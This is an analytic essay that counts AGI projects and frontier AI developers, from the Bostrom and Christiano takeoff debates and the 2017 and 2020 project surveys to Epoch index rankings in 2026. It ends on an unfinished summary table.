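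One participant in the reading group's previous session, *Superintelligence 6*, also found Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff weak. The participant thought the quick gains from spare hardware and existing text had probably been used up already, and that they could happen only once anyway. Most of the acceleration would therefore have to come from a huge increase in effort, which would begin when people noticed a promising project and joined it.

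If a small team speeds up because it attracts researchers and money, it will no longer be small when it wins. Bostrom wrote that public success might make "various powers scramble to get in on the game", which would add contenders at the critical moment. A team could avoid this competition by hiding its success, but it would then lose the outside help that was supposed to make it faster.

KatjaGrace asked the group why an abrupt intelligence explosion seemed plausible when investing money usually produces steady growth. SilentCal, a participant, answered that an AI redesigning its own mind is investing in something entirely new, and that modern economic growth would also look explosive to someone from a premodern society. KatjaGrace also noted that before the crossover, most of an AI's improvement comes from the rest of the world. The rest of the world must therefore be improving at a similar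 speed, so the leader would have no special advantage until quite late.

She also doubted that the developer of a very capable AI would necessarily control what it did. The company might sell copies to many organisations, which would adapt them to their own purposes. She suggested that a lone inventor of writing could reasonably have seen it as a good way to grab power, but probably shouldn't have hoarded it. If developers sell their systems, thousands of parties could control the world's AIs even if one project built them all.

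Christiano, who wrote a guest section for the same session, expected large groups to overtake small ones. He argued that a small group with a better technology still does less research than everyone else combined, unless its advantage is enormous, and that it usually sells or leases the technology because wider use makes it more valuable. In war, he expected countries to form coalitions and share technology until there were "at most a handful of competing factions". This is one of the few numbers anyone stated in this debate, but it refers to wartime alliances, each of which might contain several AGI projects.

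Christiano's essay "Takeoff Speeds" (2018) defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This is still very fast by historical standards, since Bostrom put the industrial economy's present doubling time at several years even in its fastest mode. Christiano's main argument was that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already be changing the economy.

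If so, companies and governments will recognize AI's value and spend heavily on it well before the final stage. A small team could then compete only if it had an advantage that their money couldn't buy. Christiano's argument makes a surprise winner less likely, but it doesn't imply many projects, because the spending could be concentrated in a few very large ones.

### Whether a slow takeoff can have one winner

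In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's picture of the future, summed up in the slogan "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". He still thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that one project could take over the world if it wanted to.

His argument began with military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought that several times in the last 300 years the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of thirty years earlier. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90 per cent chance of defeating the whole world of 1910. If progress becomes ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of three years, or even about four months, might be worth as much as a thirty-year lead was then.

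Kokotajlo then had to explain how a project could get that far ahead. In his model, every project can use all the public ideas plus its own secret ones. Suppose there are 900 public ideas, the leader has 100 secret ones, and each of ten rivals has 50. The leader can use 1,000 ideas and each rival only 950, although the rivals together know 1,400. The leader is ahead even though it hasn't done more research than the rest of the world combined, and adding more rivals wouldn't close the gap unless they pooled their ideas.

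Kokotajlo didn't expect leaks to increase as fast as research. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. A lack of income wouldn't necessarily force a project to sell its secrets either. DeepMind was losing something like a billion dollars a year, and its parent company kept funding it. England had tried and failed to keep its industrial technology at home, but he thought a whole economy leaks far more than an AI project.

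In his scenario, several leading companies stop publishing and receive huge investments or become state projects. The best company is a year ahead until leaks cut its lead to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At the speed-up given in the slogan, they would equal only 5 to 50 years, so he must have assumed that progress would be even faster by then.

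The historical comparison also involves entire countries, whereas a company that spends a billion dollars a year is about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy and would have to double about seventeen times to match it. A thirty-year lead that might be enough for Germany could therefore be far too little for a company. In the discussion that followed, Christiano argued that if a company refused to sell its technology, it would earn less and fall behind competitors that sold theirs.

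Within a few months, Kokotajlo realised that one of his key arguments was wrong, for a reason the critics had missed. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, published in January 2021, he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has 30 secret ideas and its rivals find 10 a year, so they need three years to catch up. If progress becomes ten times faster, they need only about four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 secret ideas.

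Kokotajlo compared two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Likewise, the abilities of the two AIs on Bostrom's curve move far apart while the delay between them stays at six months. Kokotajlo then added a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, to represent ideas that everybody shares. If 90 per cent of the leader's progress comes from public research, its lead in time shrinks sharply as the whole field speeds up.

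The correction makes the outcome depend on how research is divided among projects. Kokotajlo still thought that a lead of between four months and three years could be decisive, and that such leads were fairly common. But he now believed that a project could probably keep its lead if it did a large share of the relevant research itself. He suggested that a 30 per cent share at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would be enough, and at most three projects can have a share that large. On his revised view, a single winner is plausible if a few projects do most of the research, but unlikely if dozens contribute equally.

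By then Kokotajlo and Christiano agreed more than either had thought. Christiano accepted that a major world power might pull ahead and win a war easily, but he didn't expect the same of a company. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight a government if it could gain control of one through lobbying and other, less legal methods.

### Openness and a new entrant

OpenAI's founders deliberately added a project to the field. They announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit research company, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges. They wanted a leading research institution that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests when human-level AI came within reach. This reasoning assumes that other organisations would also be near the front, and that adding the right contender could make the world safer. The size of the pledges also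 suggests that the founders didn't expect a few clever people to succeed on a small budget.

The announcement prompted a debate about how much AI researchers should share. Krakovna (2016) noted in *Clopen AI* that the AI safety community itself disagreed, and that many people feared a concentration of the power to create AGI and determine its values. That fear is a reason to want more projects competing to build AGI.

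Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, agreed that openness might make it less likely that a small group would monopolise the benefits of AI, but he worried that it would make the race closer. If developers share their code and scientific ideas promptly, the leader has less time to spare around the arrival of advanced AI. It may then be unable to win if it uses any safety method that causes delay or limits performance. He was more favourable to openness about safety techniques and goals.

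This paper shows more clearly than *Superintelligence* whom Bostrom regarded as the main developers. He named Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu as examples of leading AI developers that regularly published their work and released software tools, and he mentioned OpenAI as a recent addition. He was describing AI research in general, so the list isn't a count of AGI contenders. Still, four of the five were among the richest companies in the world, and none was a small, obscure project.

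Bostrom also explained why such companies shared so much of their research. The most talented young researchers want to publish, because it builds their reputation with colleagues and future employers, so a company that insists on secrecy has trouble hiring them. Employees and interns also take ideas with them when they leave. Yudkowsky's plan had required a team that was both brilliant and secretive, which was hard to assemble in the labour market of 2016.

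Published ideas didn't make everyone an equal competitor, however, because copying an idea takes time and effort. Bostrom noted that firms do original research partly so they can keep understanding other people's. An outsider with no research group might read every paper and still be months behind. Openness would therefore help the groups just behind the leader much more than it helped the rest, and would probably add more contenders than winners.

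OpenAI's plans soon changed. Its Charter, published in April 2018, said that it would try to build AGI directly and would need substantial resources. It also expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. OpenAI feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for adequate precautions. It promised to stop competing with and start helping any other project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to AGI first. It gave a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years as a typical trigger, and left the details to case-by-case agreements.

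The pledge in OpenAI's Charter makes sense only if there are at least two contenders, and OpenAI evidently considered itself one of them. Honoring it would remove one competitor near the end of the race. In the 2013 model's terms, OpenAI was offering to merge with the leader, which widens the leader's margin most if OpenAI is the runner-up. But the pledge wouldn't apply if OpenAI distrusted the other project, and the Charter didn't cover the case where two suitable projects were equally close.

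OpenAI would also have to know how close the other project was to AGI. This would be fairly easy to judge if the project published everything, but the leaders in Kokotajlo's scenario stop publishing at this stage.

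## The surveys that counted AGI projects in 2017 and 2020

To keep its promise to help a leading rival, OpenAI had to know who its rivals were. Seth Baum's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), published five months before the Charter, was the first attempt at a complete list and found 45 active projects. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the research group Baum directs, described the 99-page survey as the result of several months' work. In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues updated it and found 72 projects.

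Both totals count attempts. A project didn't have to show any prospect of success to be included.

### What counted as a project

A group qualified if it called its work AGI, or if it was doing research to build something that would amount to AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. Whole-brain simulations also counted. The intended AI didn't have to be powerful, because a system can be general without being very capable. Fitzgerald and colleagues accepted that the boundary was fuzzy and that other researchers might draw it elsewhere.

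Pei Wang, whose NARS project is on both lists, describes AGI projects more narrowly in his online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence*. He says a typical project has a theory of intelligence, a formal model of the theory and a program that implements the model. Outsiders would find it hard to check projects against this description, since Fitzgerald and colleagues could find no code for 34 of the 72 projects.

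The surveys left out groups that worked only on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, unless the group explicitly said it was trying to build AGI. There were too many such groups to examine one by one, and they would have dominated the results. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledged that if deep learning could lead to AGI, the field would look substantially different from the one they described.

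The 2020 survey also excluded 39 groups that claimed to work on AGI, or something close to it, but showed little or no sign of doing so. Some may have used the term just to attract attention. Most of the 39 would still count as declared projects, so the total for 2020 could be as high as 111.

The 2020 survey counted a project as active if it had published any visible update, even a blog post, since the start of 2018. Its list includes Uber AI Labs, which Uber closed in 2020, and Brain2Bot, which its founder ran only until 2019. So fewer than 72 of the projects the researchers found were running on any one day in late 2020.

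### Where they looked

According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Baum searched eight years of the field's main journal, seven years of its conference proceedings, eleven technical surveys, two online lists and the web. Fitzgerald and colleagues updated the journal and conference searches and added Crunchbase, a database of companies; GitHub, a site where programmers share code; and suggestions from readers of the first survey.

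Both surveys relied on public information and mainly English-language searches, so the researchers called their totals lower bounds. They might have missed projects that published in other languages, and they had no way to find a secret military programme. Some companies also start work well before they have a website. Fitzgerald and colleagues identified six projects active in 2017 that only became publicly visible later, and guessed that about six more were hidden in 2020.

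The totals are lower bounds only if every entry counts as an AGI project. Tencent's AI laboratory is listed mainly because the company said a game-playing program would help it progress towards AGI. Blue Brain, one of the largest projects, was trying to simulate a mouse brain. A stricter reader could remove a dozen such entries and get a total below 72 without disputing any of the facts.

### Why the total rose from 45 to 72

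Most of the apparent growth came from a better search. Fitzgerald and colleagues worked out which of the projects they found in 2020 had already existed in 2017, and the revised total for 2017 was 70:

| Projects | Active in 2017 | Active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| On the 2017 list and still active | 33 | 33 |
| On the 2017 list but since ended | 12 | – |
| First found in 2020, active in both years | 24 | 24 |
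| First found in 2020, already ended | 1 | – |
| Started after 2017 | – | 15 |
| Total | 70 | 72 |

Between the two surveys, 15 projects started and 13 ended, a net gain of two. Crunchbase, GitHub and readers' suggestions accounted for 26 of the 39 projects new to the list. Using only the 2017 methods, the second survey would have found 46 projects, one more than the first.

Even the increase of two is uncertain. The revised 2017 total includes six projects that weren't visible at the time, while the 2020 total can't include any that were still invisible. Without those six, the count grew modestly, from 64 to 72.

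A bias in the other direction may be larger. Of the 45 projects on the first list, 12 (about 27 per cent) had ended by 2020, compared with only one of the 25 that the first survey had missed. Small, obscure projects are unlikely to be that much more durable. More plausibly, the researchers could find the missed projects that had survived but not the ones that had disappeared. If the missed projects had ended at the same rate as the others, there would have been about 33 of them, and the field would have shrunk from roughly 78 projects to 72. We therefore can't tell from the surveys whether the number of attempts was rising or falling, only that it probably didn't change much.

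Many of the projects that ended were at universities and stopped when their leaders retired or moved to other work. Maluuba, a company in Montréal, disappeared because Microsoft bought it and absorbed it into its own AI group.

### A few large projects and many small ones

Fitzgerald and colleagues sorted the projects into five sizes, using the number of full-time staff as the main guide but also considering funding, publications and other signs. They applied the same categories to both versions of the 2017 list:

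| | 2017, first list | 2017, revised | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to about 5 staff) | 13 | 28 | 30 |
| Small-medium (5 to 15) | 12 | 21 | 23 |
| Medium (15 to 30) | 14 | 15 | 13 |
| Medium-large (30 to 50) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Large (50 or more) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| At private companies | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| At universities | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| At public companies | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| At non-profits | 5 | 6 | 6 |
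| In government | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| No institution | 2 | 4 | 7 |

A few projects belong to two types of institution, so those rows add up to slightly more than the number of projects.

In 2020, 53 of the 72 projects had about fifteen staff or fewer. Some were one person's part-time hobby, while the largest had more than a hundred people. The four large projects were DeepMind, OpenAI, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, a European research consortium with $1 billion committed over ten years. Only Microsoft's AI research group and Vicarious, a robotics company in San Francisco, were in the next-largest size category.

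The better search raised the total by more than half, but of the 39 projects it added, 25 were small, 12 were small-medium and none was larger than medium. The typical project on the list also changed from a university group to a small private company.

Fitzgerald and colleagues looked at project sizes partly because the 2013 race model assumes an even spread of ability. If the 72 projects had been spread evenly between zero and 100 staff, about 11 would have had 15 or fewer, but 53 did. If ability follows size, there were many weak teams and a few strong ones, so the model probably overstates the effect of extra teams. But size is only a rough guide to ability, as the researchers warned.

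### Countries, goals and shared leaders

The figure of 37 countries for 2020 includes every country with a formal partner in a project, and the Human Brain Project alone covered 19. The projects had their headquarters in 23 countries, with 32 in the United States, five in China, four in Britain, and three each in Australia, Canada, Russia and Switzerland. Six of the nine projects with a base or partner in China also involved the United States, so the list shows little sign of separate American and Chinese national efforts.

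Only nine projects had identifiable military connections, mostly grants for basic research. The researchers found no government pursuing AGI for strategic advantage. This doesn't test Bostrom's expectation that states would take control of projects that were close to a takeoff, because nobody claimed to be that close.

In their public statements, 38 projects said they wanted to benefit humanity and 26 said they wanted to advance knowledge, with some naming both. Only three named profit as a goal, although 45 were at for-profit companies. The researchers recorded explicit statements and didn't guess at motives. If the stated goals were sincere, many teams might have been fairly content to see another team succeed, which would make the race less dangerous under the 2013 model. But a company has good reasons to say it wants to help humanity even if it would not be content to see another team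 succeed.

Some of the projects were also connected. Ben Goertzel led both OpenCog and SingularityNET, Henry Markram had started both Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences ran two of the projects in China. Counting each pair as one project reduces the total only from 72 to 69, but it reduces the number of large projects from four to three.

Other projects had looser links. DeepMind and OpenAI collaborated on safety research, and Marcus Hutter, who led the AIXI project in Australia, was on leave at DeepMind. Fitzgerald and colleagues took such links as a sign that parts of the field were cooperating more than writers on AI races assumed. The newly found projects had fewer such links.

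### How many could have won

The surveys show that more than a few groups were trying to build AGI, but few early writers had claimed otherwise. Neither survey tested the more important claim, that few groups could succeed. Fitzgerald and colleagues wrote that a project's capability mattered more than its size, but that they couldn't judge capability from public statements.

Their data do allow a rough estimate of the number of contenders, provided the test is explicit. One possible test is staff, since a larger team can try more ideas and run more experiments. Another is money and computers. Six of the 72 projects belonged to public companies: Baidu, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Tencent and Uber. OpenAI makes a seventh with a large company behind it, because Microsoft had invested $1 billion in it in 2019. The number of contenders in 2020 would then be:

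| Test for a contender | Projects that pass |
|---|---|
| More than about 5 staff | 42 |
| At least about 15 staff | 19 |
| Backing from a large technology company | 7 |
| At least about 30 staff | 6 |
| At least about 50 staff | 4 |
| At least about 30 staff and such backing | 3 |

The three projects that pass the last test are DeepMind, Microsoft's own group, and OpenAI, which Microsoft backed. Anyone who thought that staff and money were decisive could reasonably have expected about three to seven contenders. Moving the size cutoff among the largest projects changes this range little, because sizes drop off so steeply, but the count jumps to 19 if teams of fifteen can win.

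These tests have obvious faults. The researchers judged only the part of each organisation that worked on AGI, so Baidu and Tencent count as small-medium even though either could have hired hundreds of people within a year. The Human Brain Project passes the staff test, but it mainly studied neuroscience and brain simulation.

More seriously, judging projects by size assumes that success depends on size, which was the main point in dispute. If success depended on a few deep insights, as Yudkowsky believed, any of the 30 small projects might have been a contender, and the large ones might have been wasting their money. Fitzgerald and colleagues wrote that a small, underfunded group might just get lucky.

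### The lists and the later frontier

In hindsight, the size and funding tests worked well. Both surveys listed OpenAI and DeepMind, which became frontier developers, among the largest projects. Both also listed Facebook because of CommAI, a medium-sized project to develop general-purpose agents. The company, now called Meta, later released the Llama language models, but these came from a different line of work.

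Most of the other listed projects never produced a general model near the frontier. They include long-running projects such as Soar and Cyc, and Vicarious, which had raised tens of millions of dollars. Confident claims about a project did not reliably predict its success. In 2016 Kimera, an Oregon company, announced that its assistant, Nigel, was the first AGI technology ready for commercial use. Wang had suggested in 2011 that NARS might reach human level by 2021.

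None of the 39 projects that appeared only on the second list became a frontier developer. The extra searching was necessary for a fair count of attempts, but it did not help identify the eventual leaders.

Fitzgerald and colleagues considered Google Brain, Google's other large AI group besides DeepMind, but left it out because it concentrated on narrow AI. Yet its researchers had helped invent the transformer, the type of neural network behind later language models, and Google merged the group with DeepMind in 2023. Fitzgerald's team also searched carefully for AGI projects at seven other large companies, including Alibaba, Amazon and Apple, and found none. Alibaba later developed Qwen, a widely used family of language models. When progress came from scaling up models, a company with enough computers and deep-learning staff could enter the field quickly without having declared an AGI project.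 The survey's rule about deep learning kept such companies off the list.

Other developers were missing because they didn't exist yet. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, a few months after the researchers finished collecting data, and xAI and DeepSeek followed in 2023. A later encyclopedia entry, *Artificial General Intelligence*, names OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic as companies that aim to create AGI, but also gives the 2020 figure of 72 projects, which doesn't include Anthropic. Anthropic's founders were part of OpenAI in 2020, and OpenAI was on the list, but a count of organisations can't show how many competitors their members will later found.

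## How many developers entered after 2020, by four measures

Anthropic was one of many developers that entered after the 2020 survey, once scaling had become a recipe that anyone with enough chips and engineers could follow. Another list of declared projects would reveal little about these newcomers, since by 2026 almost any AI company could claim to be building AGI. Four narrower tests are more useful:

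- The developer has raised or committed at least $1 billion to build general models.
- It has trained a model with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about half as many as GPT-4 needed.
- Its best model is within eight points of the strongest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score.
- It has held first place on that index.

The data for all but the first come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the development of AI.

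This section counts every developer as an entrant except OpenAI and Google, which owns DeepMind. Those two became leaders, but they were already training large general models in 2020. Meta and Microsoft count as entrants because they built their competitive general models later, although they were on the survey's list.

### A billion dollars

A company can pass the funding test before it has built anything. The count below uses funding that companies or investors announced, or that newspapers reported, up to the end of 2025. Some funding never becomes public, so the count is a minimum and is less reliable than the counts based on Epoch's data.

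Eight companies founded since 2020 have each raised at least $1 billion. Anthropic passed that mark in 2023, as did Inflection, which raised $1.3 billion in a single round. Elon Musk's xAI raised $6 billion in May 2024, and Moonshot AI in Beijing and Safe Superintelligence each raised about $1 billion the same year. In 2025, Mistral in Paris raised €1.7 billion, and Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI raised $2 billion each. Cohere, a Canadian company, also passed $1 billion over several rounds, but it is not among the eight because it was founded in 2019.

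At seven of the eight newer companies (all but Moonshot), at least one founder had helped start or worked at OpenAI or DeepMind. Hanson had argued in 2011 that departing employees would carry a firm's ideas to its competitors, and these founders also had reputations that attracted investors. Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion by April 2025 but had no model on the market at the end of that year.

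Nine older technology companies also qualify: Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia in the United States, and Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei and Tencent in China. All nine have built general models and spend billions of dollars a year on research and data centres. In February 2025 Alibaba pledged to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, over three years. But these budgets also pay for computers that the companies rent to customers, and outsiders can't tell how much goes into building models. If the test required a published figure for model-building alone, most of the nine would fail it.

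Adding OpenAI and Google brings the count to 20. Another six are borderline. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, funded it but did not publish a total. Three other Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and Baichuan, reach roughly $1 billion only if one adds up many smaller funding rounds. Apple has plenty of money but has mostly built small models for its own devices. Humain, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025, plans to build data centres as well as models. Including all six would make the total 26.

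Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff in March 2024, so 19 is a better figure than 20 for companies still competing at the end of 2025. In October 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *AI #190*, listed Nvidia's plan to buy Reflection. That purchase would lower the count by one more, because Nvidia is already included.

### Training at the scale of GPT-4

In June 2025 Epoch AI listed 33 publicly known models that had probably taken at least 10²⁵ operations to train. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives an estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations (6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion).

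Many developers don't publish such details, so Epoch had to infer some of the figures from benchmark scores. When it tried this method on models with known training compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method would have put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B over the threshold, though the model's actual training compute was about a fifth below it.

The 33 models came from 12 developers. OpenAI built eight of them, Google six and Anthropic five. Inflection, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Zhipu had two each, and Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and Nvidia had one each. Counting each model as a separate competitor would overstate the number of competitors almost threefold.

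The count also depends on how strictly one reads "GPT-4's scale". Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. If developers had to match that figure, Aramco, Huawei, Inflection and Nvidia would drop out. Eight would remain, including Mistral, which matches it exactly.

Epoch AI found another 22 models that might have passed 10²⁵ but probably hadn't. Since then, Alibaba has probably become the thirteenth developer to pass 10²⁵. Epoch's 2026 table of models gives a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025. The same table puts DeepSeek's V4 Pro, from April 2026, at 9.7 × 10²⁴, which is 3 per cent below the threshold.

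Few state-backed developers come close to the threshold. The clearest example of one on the list is Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company, whose Metabrain model exceeds the threshold by only 10 per cent. The Technology Innovation Institute, owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, trained Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion tokens in 2023. By the rule of thumb, that took 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the threshold.

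Money and chips don't always lead to a model of this size either. Epoch named Microsoft among the companies with enough hardware for large-scale training, but none of Microsoft's own models is on the list. Microsoft had access to OpenAI's models, so it had less need to build one this large itself.

The threshold also becomes a worse measure of a developer's standing each year, because newer methods get more out of the same computation. DeepSeek's V3.2, from December 2025, took about a fifth as many operations as GPT-4 and scores 21 points higher on Epoch's index. Inflection meets the threshold while DeepSeek and Moonshot do not, even though DeepSeek's and Moonshot's 2025 models were far stronger than anything Inflection had built. The threshold is a good record of which developers could afford a very large training run in 2023 or 2024, but it doesn't reliably show which were competitive in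 2026.

The field looks crowded at a threshold of 10²³ training operations, a hundredth of the one used here. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* counted five models above that threshold in existence by 2020, 32 by 2022 and at least 127 by 2024. These are again counts of models, not developers, but they suggest that training runs of this size quickly went from exceptional to routine.

### Close to the best model

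Mid-June 2026 is the latest date for which a single edition of the index has comparable scores for most of the main developers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was then the strongest model. The table lists the highest-scoring model from each of nine developers. The last column shows how long the listed model came out after the first model from any developer to reach that score. It is a new calculation from Epoch's scores and release dates.

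| Developer | Best model | Score | Points behind | Delay at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | – | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 0.3 | 7 weeks |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 6.2 | 2 weeks |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6.7 | 4 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 154.3 | 7.0 | 2 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 8.1 | 6 months |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 8.6 | 7 months |
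| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 9.9 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 149.7 | 11.6 | 8–9 months |

Five developers were within eight points of the leader, and three of them (Anthropic, Meta and xAI) were entrants. Eight points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so a developer that far behind trails by about half a numbered generation. Any cutoff is arbitrary. Only OpenAI and Anthropic were within five points, and eight developers were within ten. Alibaba missed the eight-point cutoff by a tenth of a point, far less than the uncertainty in its score.

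The count is also a minimum, because Epoch can't score a model without enough benchmark results. For example, its table lists Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra without an overall score.

By November the leaders had moved well ahead of these scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reportedly set a record of 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A developer now needed 166 to be within eight points of the record, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reportedly scored 166 in October (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). At least three developers therefore still met the eight-point test. Meta and xAI would have needed to gain about 12 points since the spring to join them.

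The top three developers were in the same order on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index as on Epoch's index. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses different benchmarks, so its scores aren't comparable with Epoch's. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A week later, Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60.

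### What a gap on the index means

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The average score gap was eight points. Most of the strongest open-weight models came from Chinese developers. Epoch had earlier found that Chinese models, open or closed, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

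A gap in points doesn't correspond to a fixed lag in months. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain the eight points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but open-weight models that were eight points behind lagged by only four months. In June, Google was six points behind, even though its best model, released in February, had come out only two weeks after the first model to reach that score. Google fell behind because it went four months without releasing a better model while OpenAI and Anthropic released several.

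Converting a gap on the index into months to AGI is even harder, because no score on the index stands for AGI. Epoch fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Nobody knows whether AGI would score 200 or 400, or whether a model could score very highly and still be unable to do most of what people do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two that topped its index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

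Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise their models for particular benchmarks, which makes those models look more capable than they are. A follower that does this more than the leader will seem closer than it is. The gap also varies by subject. Open-weight models were six to seven months behind on cybersecurity in October, a larger lag than Epoch had found for general ability in May. Which model leads can also vary by subject. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave Astra 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but Fable led on software engineering by 167 to 164. If AGI depends mostly on automating AI research, the software score might be more informative than the overall one.

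A lag also describes the past, because it measures the time since another developer had a model as good as the follower's. The follower may need more or less time than that to match today's leader. It might catch up quickly by copying published methods, or fall further behind for lack of chips. Bogaart and colleagues reported that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity had gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. A developer with a seventh of its rival's computing capacity might stay seven months behind for years, or drop out of contention if the next advance takes much more computation.

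Finally, the index covers models that Epoch can test, and companies can use a new model internally before releasing it. If one developer holds its models back for six months and another for six weeks, the gap between their released models is a poor measure of the gap between their internal ones. This matters especially for arguments about takeoff, in which the critical AI might be one that its developer never sells.

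### Changes at the top

Epoch's table covers scores from GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023 to June 2026. Epoch counts 17 models that led the index after GPT-4, with a median of about seven weeks at the top. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported this as the lead changing hands 17 times. But OpenAI often overtook its own models, so the lead passed from one developer to another only eight times:

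| Developer in the lead | Leading models | From | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | 12 September 2024 | 194 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
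| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 187 by mid-June 2026 |

The table has 16 leaders after GPT-4. The seventeenth is probably Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, the same day OpenAI released the slightly higher-scoring GPT-5.3 Codex. All these leaders came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

On these dates, OpenAI led for about 86 per cent of the period, Anthropic for 10 per cent and Google for 4 per cent. The lead was far more stable than a seven-week median suggests. OpenAI lost it four times and regained it within three months each time.

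Some of these changes are small enough to depend on the edition of the index, because Epoch refits it as new results arrive, which can slightly shift the scores of old models. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, ProPakistani reported that it had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160, but Epoch's later table has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro leads for two weeks in February and March in the scores Epoch used for its May estimate of open models, but never leads in the later edition. The count is therefore eight changes of developer by mid-June, give or take two or three, and none of these revisions adds a fourth developer.

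xAI has come fairly close. When it released Grok 4.20 in February 2026, the model was 1.6 points below the leader. In April, Meta's Muse Spark was 3.3 points below. No Chinese model has ever led. The best of them in mid-June, Qwen3.7-Max, would have been first only if Alibaba had released it six months earlier.

Anthropic regained the lead in the autumn. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart listed Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra as tied for first on the index, and on 9 November Claude Fable 5.2 moved clearly ahead of both. By then Epoch had a new statistical method that also estimates the chance that one model is better than another. Epoch put the chance that Astra was more capable than Opus 5.5 at 72 per cent, so Astra was probably ahead despite the tie. The chance that Astra was more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which scored about three points lower, was 99 per cent. A gap of a few points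 can therefore reflect a real difference, even though the uncertainty range around each model's score is much wider.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the Artificial Analysis index until Fable 5.2 passed it. The lead also depended on how long the models were allowed to work. The blogger thezvi noted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable led only at its maximum setting, and that the top models tied at 62 at the next setting down. The same three companies topped both indexes in November, but a different choice of benchmarks or settings could change which came first.

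### Dozens and a handful

The four counts range from 20 to three:

| Test | Date and source | Developers | Entrants | Who passes | Borderline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
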